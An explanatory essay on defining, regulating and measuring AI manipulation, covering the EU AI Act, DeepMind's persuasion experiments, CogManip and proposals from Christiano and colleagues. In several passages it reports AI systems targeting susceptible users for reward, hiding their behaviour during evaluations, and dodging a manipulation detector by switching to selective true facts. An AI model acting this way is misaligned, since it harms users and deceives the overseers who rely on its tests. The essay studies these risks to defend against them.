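Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) try to prevent manipulation without having to recognise it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, their report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, is about how to get a system to answer honestly about what it knows. They want honest answers to questions people can understand, such as whether everyone in a predicted future is alive. But these answers would not distinguish random events from a clever plan that works in ways people don't understand, so a manipulative plan could go unreported.

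The main example for this method is a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer. Five years after seeing it, a woman decides to devote her life to making paperclips, and nothing in her reasoning looks wrong to her. She could have seen many other advertisements, and beforehand she had no strong preference about which one to watch. Nearly all the versions of her who saw a different one would dislike a world full of paperclips, so a system that averages the judgments of these versions will reject that outcome. The method assumes that subtle manipulation is rare unless somebody selects an action very carefully.

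The judges come from a chain of delegation. The woman chooses which possible version of herself to trust tomorrow, based on simple things such as whether that version has eaten and is safe. The chosen version does the same for the next day, and so on, until a much later version judges the system's action.

The result depends heavily on how the system combines their judgements. Suppose there are 1,000 possible advertisements, and 999 versions of the woman score the paperclip world −1. If the converted version scores it 100, the average is about −0.9 and the system rejects it, but if she scores it 2,000, the average is about +1 and the system accepts it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that combining judges raises difficult questions, which they expect researchers to resolve.

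A commenter on Byrnes's post gives another example, in which a system can show someone experiences that make her care more about cats or more about dogs. The first experience moves her by 1/2 in one direction or the other, the second by 1/4 and the third by 1/8. By choosing only experiences that favour cats, the system could move her by almost 1. But if both kinds of experience are equally common, her possible selves are spread evenly around her present position, so their average is the same as that position.

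Now suppose only one experience is available, and it moves her by 1 towards cats. If the designer gives equal weight to having it and not having it, the average moves by 1/2. If the experience would be difficult to arrange, the designer might give it less weight. The method therefore leaves the system little room to steer her, but the result depends on the designer's weights.

Christiano and colleagues describe other problems. To protect someone from a human or artificial adversary, the system has to consider what the adversary might have done instead, and it is unclear whether a system can answer such questions. The average can also be wrong. If most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, the versions of a person who breathe normal air are a small minority, and the method would treat madness as the correct result of reflection. They propose giving more weight to conditions like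 those in which humans have lived before. Trusting what would happen by default is not enough, because an adversary may already be at work.

For the woman who meets the missionary, the verdict depends on her surroundings. If she met him by coincidence, most of her possible selves never convert, and their average judgment is against the new life. If every school and club she might have liked teaches the same false doctrine, most of her possible selves believe it, and their average judgment favors it. A true idea that appears in only one of a thousand equally attractive books has the same problem as the advertisement. Her other selves may accept it if it comes with a proof they can check, but probably not if its truth becomes clear only through long experience.

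Another commenter on Byrnes's post proposes that a person's values decide which of her possible paths count and that those paths determine her values. The aim is a stable result in which the two agree, but there may be more than one. For example, the woman's converted selves could approve of the path through the missionary, while her other selves could exclude it.

Christiano and colleagues say that averaging is their best guess and that it needs much more work. The commenter who discussed cats and dogs expects averaging to fail for extremely intelligent systems if people only delegate to future humans. He is more hopeful if people can hand over to a trustworthy AI system before systems become that intelligent.

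### Human judgement instead of a definition

Seth Herd, who commented on a draft of Byrnes's post, agrees that no sharp line exists but thinks we can manage without one. People can decide case by case what they consider manipulation, and instruct an AI system to avoid it and to tell them about borderline cases. The resulting future won't be exactly what they want most, because that isn't well defined, but Herd expects them to like it very much.

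This is most convincing where people's judgements agree. A designer doesn't need a theory of free will to stop a companion chatbot from threatening to harm itself whenever the user says goodbye. Byrnes also sees some hope in the fact that people have built science and government while picturing free will as uncaused. An early AI system might develop the same picture and accomplish a great deal before it stopped relying on it.

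Another commenter returned to the pink ponies example to challenge Herd. Suppose the system wants ponies and avoids only what the person would call manipulation. It could steer the conversation so that she never asks the awkward question, or arrange for someone less suspicious to ask it. The commenter would call this severe manipulation, although the person herself would not. Herd replied that a system that truly wants to follow instructions would use its whole intelligence to avoid manipulating the person, rather than look for gaps in her judgement. She can also stop the system if it is honest when asked.

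The disagreement is largely about what training produces. The commenter expects current methods to leave systems with some desire for positive feedback, which would take the place of the ponies. There is some support for this worry. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated ratings, and it learned to single out the users who rewarded harmful replies.

Herd's approach handles the missionary case reasonably well if the missionary is open about his aim. He can tell the woman that he will keep describing the joys of his faith because he wants her to convert, and she can accept this or ask him to stop. Her consent gives her a say in how he influences her, but it doesn't make his doctrine true. Consenting can also turn out to be a mistake. One commenter argued that consent turns manipulation into guidance, as in therapy or coaching. Another answered that a fair number of people agree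 to therapy and later feel that the therapist manipulated them.

A system could also learn to imitate human judgements of which interactions are good or bad, and avoid the bad ones. Byrnes expects people who work on language models to see this as the obvious solution. He sees it as giving up on an exact definition, and his main concern is that the judgements can change. Suppose people accept any message that moves public opinion by no more than 1 point on a 100-point scale, and developers regularly retrain the system on people's latest judgements. Fifty rounds could move opinion by 50 points without anyone rejecting a message.

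Byrnes is unsure how serious this problem is, because a system that respects people's norms might notice the pattern and object to it. Another commenter suggests having the system judge whole courses of future events by present standards, so that it can't use future people's approval to justify a change. Such a system would reject the 50-point shift if people today would reject it, but it would also reject changes that future people had good reasons to make, unless people today could already recognise those reasons.

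## What laws and tests enforce without an exact definition

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, although the Act does not define manipulation exactly. An authority instead has to prove several narrower claims about a system and its effects. Developers' tests are narrower still, since they count particular tactics or measure how much people change their minds in a conversation.

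### What an authority has to prove

Franklin and colleagues analysed the draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, and the main clause of the enacted law keeps most of its wording. Under that clause, an authority has to show that:

- the system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques"
- the aim or effect of these techniques is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
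- people therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken
- the decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

We can apply these conditions to the chatbot that sells a subscription by mentioning its loyal subscribers but not the coming price increase. The message isn't subliminal in the usual sense, because the user can read it, but it may still be deceptive. Franklin and colleagues' proposed definition of deception includes obscuring a system's goals, and this chatbot appears to give advice when its goal is to sell a subscription.

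It is harder to establish whether the user made an informed decision. Franklin and colleagues consider a decision informed only if the user understands the information, the information is accurate, nobody manipulates her, and she understands the AI system's influence. The condition about manipulation makes this definition circular, since the law uses informed decisions to determine which manipulative techniques it prohibits. An authority can still check the other conditions. In this case, the user had misleadingly incomplete information and didn't know what the chatbot was trying to achieve.

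The record of one conversation can't show what the user would have decided after a different message, but an experiment can show this for a group. In this example, 80% of users agree after the message about loyal subscribers, and 20% of comparable users agree after the one about the price increase. This means at least 75% of those who agreed after the first message would have refused after the second, though the authority can't tell which ones.

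The requirement of significant harm probably excludes this case, because most people can afford a few months of an overpriced subscription. Consumer protection law might still apply. If the chatbot used the same method to sell a pensioner an investment that could cost her most of her savings, the harm would be much easier to prove.

### Systems that nobody designed to manipulate

The clause also covers techniques that only have the effect of distorting behaviour, although the word "purposefully" might suggest that someone has to intend the manipulation. According to the Act's introductory recitals, the provider need not have intended the harm either. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 also discuss systems that learn manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback.

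Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated ratings. Nobody told it to encourage harmful behaviour in susceptible users, but it did so systematically and earned reward for it. Franklin and colleagues would accept this as evidence of purpose. The evidence would be much weaker for a recommender that showed bait once while choosing at random.

A second clause prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes significant harm. Parliament's draft included vulnerabilities due to personality traits, and Franklin and colleagues wanted to widen this to psychological traits, such as how suggestible someone is. The enacted clause covers only age, disability and a person's social or economic situation. If a chatbot targets users because they are gullible, an authority would therefore usually have to rely on the main clause.

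Franklin and colleagues also recommended that the law cover the distortion of preferences, because a change in what people want may affect their behaviour only much later. The enacted law still refers to behaviour. A recommender that gradually hooks a user may escape the prohibition until she makes a harmful decision, and by then it may be hard to link that decision to recommendations from months earlier.

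The AI Act covers harm that accumulates over time, but Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that it will prevent a chatbot used for emotional support from worsening someone's mental state through many seemingly insignificant conversations. Telling users that they are talking to an AI system may not help, since they can become attached to it anyway, and Krook cites evidence that such labels can increase their trust.

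Krook also describes a British inquest into the death of a teenager to whom Instagram and Pinterest had recommended more than 20,000 images and videos about self-harm. He reports that the coroner found the recommender had directly contributed to her death. Harm that builds up can therefore sometimes be traced to a system, but here the finding came only after she had died.

### Google DeepMind's experiments with 10,101 people

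Developers want to find manipulation before they release a model, but they can't ethically cause significant harm in their tests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* therefore uses smaller stakes. It reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, investments and health supplements.

Participants first rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the subject with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had the hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. In one group, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the other, it had only the goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information.

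The following table shows how many of the participants who initially leaned the other way switched sides.

| Subject | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The study reports these results as odds ratios. For investments, the odds of switching were about 1.87 (0.65/0.35) with the model told to manipulate and about 0.54 with the cards, so the odds ratio is 3.44. For health supplements it is only 1.42, partly because so many people switched with the cards alone. Those cards looked like reviews from other users, while the investment cards presented the views of analysts.

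Participants could also act on their opinions, for example by giving up part of their bonus payment. Of those who talked to the model told to manipulate, 62% put bonus money into their chosen investment strategy, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In the policy experiments, 15% of the first group and 12% of the second donated to a campaign group, which was not a significant difference. Indian participants were more likely than the others to act on their opinions in the policy and health experiments, although fewer became more convinced of their initial opinion. A change of opinion therefore does not reliably predict the change of behaviour that Article 5 requires.

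A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the first model's instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they didn't. But 49% of participants switched sides with those instructions and 46% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all three subjects and four measures of success, telling the model to manipulate made a significant difference in only 3 of 12 comparisons.

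Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had blamed outsiders or cast doubt on other sources of information. The link between fear and less persuasion may not be causal, because the model may have used fear mainly with people who were already resisting.

The counts also depend on the second model's judgement. It was right on 95% of clear examples labelled by experts, but it agreed with two human raters on only 57% of a harder set made up largely of borderline replies. Experts who reviewed some of these replies agreed slightly more with the model than with the other human raters, but their agreement with either was close to chance. People may not judge borderline cases consistently enough for a detector to learn from their labels.

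### CogManip

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the participants with a language model to compare 13 models in 1,000 scenarios. Each scenario gives the simulated user a situation, a question and some weaknesses. In one, a man about to retire can't afford to lose any of his pension money and is choosing between safe deposits and riskier products with higher returns.

GPT-4o plays the user for four turns. The model being tested receives a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and writes down its reasoning before each reply. The user sees only the reply. GPT-4o then judges both the reasoning and the replies, scoring each of 15 tactics from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150.

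Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, significantly more than the other nine models. These four are among the most capable of the 13, but GPT-5.4 is about as capable and scored lower, so greater ability doesn't have to come with more manipulation. No model flatly denied something the user had experienced, or stuck to an error after the user pointed it out. The models used subtler tactics, such as excessive empathy and pretending to be neutral.

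Pretended neutrality is hard to tell from real neutrality. In a further test, instructions to be objective and respect the user's autonomy lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score for creating dependence by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03, but raised its score for pretending to be neutral. Yue and colleagues suggest that the model may simply have worded its answers more cautiously. Such false alarms are likely under the judge's instructions, which warn against giving zeros lightly and count even one unnecessary sympathetic sentence if the model planned it.

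Fourteen people also scored 1,680 of the conversations. Adjusted for each person's strictness, their scores had a correlation of 0.459 with the judge's. One set of scores therefore accounts for only about 21% of the variation in the other, though Yue and colleagues consider the correlation strong evidence that the judge is reliable.

The judge also rated how well the user resisted. Averaged by model and type of scenario, resistance correlated with the manipulation score at −0.89. This is weak evidence about real people, because the same judge gave both scores and GPT-4o was instructed to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the other model targeted a weakness. Simulated users can also change how the tested model behaves. When *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* used them in place of people, the share of replies with manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when the model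 was instructed to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it was not.

CogManip gives every model a hidden goal, so it doesn't show what the models would do without one. This makes it better suited to comparing how models pursue the same hidden goals than to estimating how often they manipulate people.

### Predicting how far people will move

Shen and colleagues had participants rate their own beliefs, which avoided the problem of who should label the outcome. When the model had a harmful hidden aim, the odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief were about twice as high. The best automatic score, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of only 0.14 with the size of the change in belief.

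Language models achieved moderate correlations when they predicted the change directly, but even the best model was only slightly more accurate than always predicting no change. Its predictions were off by an average of 14.3 points on the 100-point scale. Beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other, so predicting no change would have been off by 15.7. Llama-3.1-70B, given only the conversation and the participant's initial rating, was off by 16.6 points, which is worse than predicting no change.

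### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

A developer also has to decide which result is bad enough to act on. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the capabilities that require extra precautions. Roughly, a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The threshold isn't numerical, so someone still has to judge whether an odds ratio of 3.44 for a fictitious investment comes close to it.

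By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said it would address persuasion by other means, such as restrictions on political campaigning. The two companies therefore disagreed about whether manipulation needs a capability threshold.

### From a few conversations to months of use

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 conversations and finds no harmful manipulation. If real conversations resemble the tested ones, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. A service with a million conversations a day could still have up to 3,000 harmful ones.

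The test can also miss a small group of users, such as the susceptible 2% whom Williams and colleagues' chatbot singled out. A test with 35 randomly chosen users has about an even chance of including none of them. Testing more conversations doesn't solve the problem Franklin and colleagues point to, that some systems have learned to recognise an evaluation and suspend their unwanted behaviour until it is over.

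Neither the DeepMind experiments nor those by Shen and colleagues measured how long the changes lasted, which matters a great deal when people return every day. Suppose each daily conversation moves a user's belief by 10 points, and a fraction r of the total change survives until the next day. The total then approaches

10 / (1 − r).

If none of the shift from one conversation survives to the next, the user never moves by more than 10 points. If half survives, the total shift approaches 20 points, and if 90% survives, it approaches 100, the whole length of the scale. A test of one conversation gives the same result in all three cases.

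### When the score becomes a training target

Developers may want to use these measurements in training, but doing so can make them less informative. In an invented example, a sales chatbot chooses among three kinds of reply. For each kind, the table shows the chatbot's reward for sales, how often a judge reports a manipulative tactic, and how far the user's opinion of the product moves.

| Reply | Sales reward | Reported by the judge | Change of opinion |
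|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced advice | 1.0 | never | 5 points |
| Appeal to fear | 2.0 | 90% | 20 points |
| Selective true facts | 1.8 | 5% | 20 points |

Without a penalty, the chatbot learns to appeal to fear. If each report deducts 2 points, the appeal to fear scores 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, balanced advice scores 1, and selective facts score 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7, so the chatbot switches to selective facts. Reported manipulation falls from 90% to 5%, but users' opinions move just as far as before. The booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on filtered data made a similar switch, from lying to talking users out of their trips.

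The developer could instead penalise the change in the user's opinion. At 0.1 points of reward for each point of change, balanced advice is worth 0.5, the appeal to fear 0 and selective facts −0.2, so the chatbot gives balanced advice. But the same penalty takes 4 points off a truthful warning that the product is dangerous if it moves a user's opinion by 40 points. To avoid this, the developer needs to measure change from a baseline that already includes the warning, such as the opinion users would form after reading a fair summary. The DeepMind study's cards can't provide this baseline because they were designed to favour one side.

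A detector of tactics could also block a reply before the user sees it. On the difficult examples, human raters found that about 30% of the replies flagged by the DeepMind study's judge were harmless. Blocking every flagged reply would sometimes stop a chatbot from mentioning a real danger, while replies that manipulate by presenting facts selectively would mostly get through.

A safety filter with a forbidden region has to predict where the user's belief will end up. Suppose it must keep her confidence in a false claim below 80. The best predictions in Shen and colleagues' study had a typical error (root mean square) of about 20 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the filter has to intervene whenever it predicts more than about 47 to be 95% sure of staying below 80. It would interrupt many conversations in which the user was still undecided.

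A proven violation of Article 5 rules out the whole product, because an authority doesn't have to weigh it against the system's benefits to other users. Experiments like DeepMind's could help prove that a system changes people's decisions. Because they use fictitious funds and supplements, they can't prove significant harm. An authority would also need evidence from real use or a convincing reason to expect such harm.
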